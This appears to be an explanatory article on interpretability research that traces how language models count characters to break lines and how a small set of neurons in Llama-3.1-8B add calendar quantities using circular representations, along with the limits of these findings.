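To check whether any odd insertion would have the same effect, they tried 180 two-character strings in the same place, half of them a repeated character. Most had a moderate effect and usually left the newline as the top prediction. A few had a much larger effect, including "@@", ">>", "}}" and "||", most of which look like code or separators. Strings that disrupted the heads' attention more also tended to change the newline probability more.

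The effect also appeared with prompts that required an explicit comparison of lengths, whichever order the answers came in. When the text after "@@" was longer than the alternative, the model chose the alternative as the shorter one. This is consistent with the model measuring length from "@@" instead of from the start of the text.

The experiment is strong evidence about the heads because the researchers found the string by studying the heads, before testing its effect on the output. It is weaker evidence about the curve, since a model that stored the count on a straight line would also make errors if it started counting from the wrong place. Strings that look like code might also make a newline less likely for unrelated reasons, such as suggesting that the text is no longer wrapped prose. Inserting "@@" while holding the heads' attention at its original values would show whether the effect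 comes from the change in attention or from these other reasons.

### Circles in the neurons that add

Feucht and colleagues used the same kind of tracing on calendar questions, which Llama-3.1-8B answers using ordinary addition, and located that addition in the MLP of layer 18. The sum forms there at the last token of the prompt, but they could not reliably find a calendar circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25.

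Most of that MLP's contribution to accuracy on plain sums comes from 28 neurons, about 0.2% of its total. Setting them to zero cut the model's accuracy from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others to zero cut it only to 86%.

These neurons use the model's circles for numbers rather than its circles for calendar terms. Each neuron writes into the plane of one circle, and the neurons for that circle together produce a vector whose angle gives the sum. When the researchers removed only the two neurons with period 2, which encode whether the sum is odd or even, probability moved from the right answer to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity, as one would expect if that circle supplies the parity.

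A boundary head's matrix can turn a curve only by a fixed amount, but adding months requires a different turn for each question. Neurons in this kind of MLP can achieve this because each one multiplies two readings of the activation. In about 17 of the 28, one reading depends on the starting month, day or hour and the other on the number to add. Products like these are enough to add two angles, since

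cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

Feucht and colleagues do not show that the neurons follow this formula exactly. They also do not show how later layers turn 14 into February, so the calendar circle may still have a role in that step.

### How far the line-breaking result extends

Researchers have traced the full line-breaking circuit in only one model, and outsiders cannot check its weights. T-Tech's study found similar count curves in open models but did not examine the attention heads. Bassi and Tomar examined heads in Gemma and Qwen models on other tasks, but they multiplied each curve only by the query matrix. They could not test whether a head moves one curve onto another, because that test also requires the key matrix.

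Dunefsky and colleagues found a related pattern in a task where the model must write a sentence of a given length. Three heads in layer 18 read the target length from the prompt, and their combined output grew smoothly until just before the sentence reached that length. This looks like the same kind of countdown, but we cannot tell from the size of a head's output whether its matrices rotate a curve.

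Parts of the original circuit also remain unexplained. Gurnee and colleagues do not know how the model combines the lengths of earlier lines, which usually differ slightly, into one line width. It might use the longest length or an average of the most recent ones. They also did not study how the model handles uncertainty about the count, words that span several tokens, several likely next words of different lengths, or documents whose width changes partway through.

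Line breaking is an unusually convenient task to study because language models are trained on a lot of wrapped text and learn to break lines well, and because researchers can compute the correct count and width for every token. Even so, the team needed dictionary features to discover which quantities to measure, and then had to work out the geometry by hand. They describe their result as "an existence proof more than a general recipe", and write that the approach takes a lot of researcher time and would be difficult for concepts that nobody knows how to put on a numerical scale.
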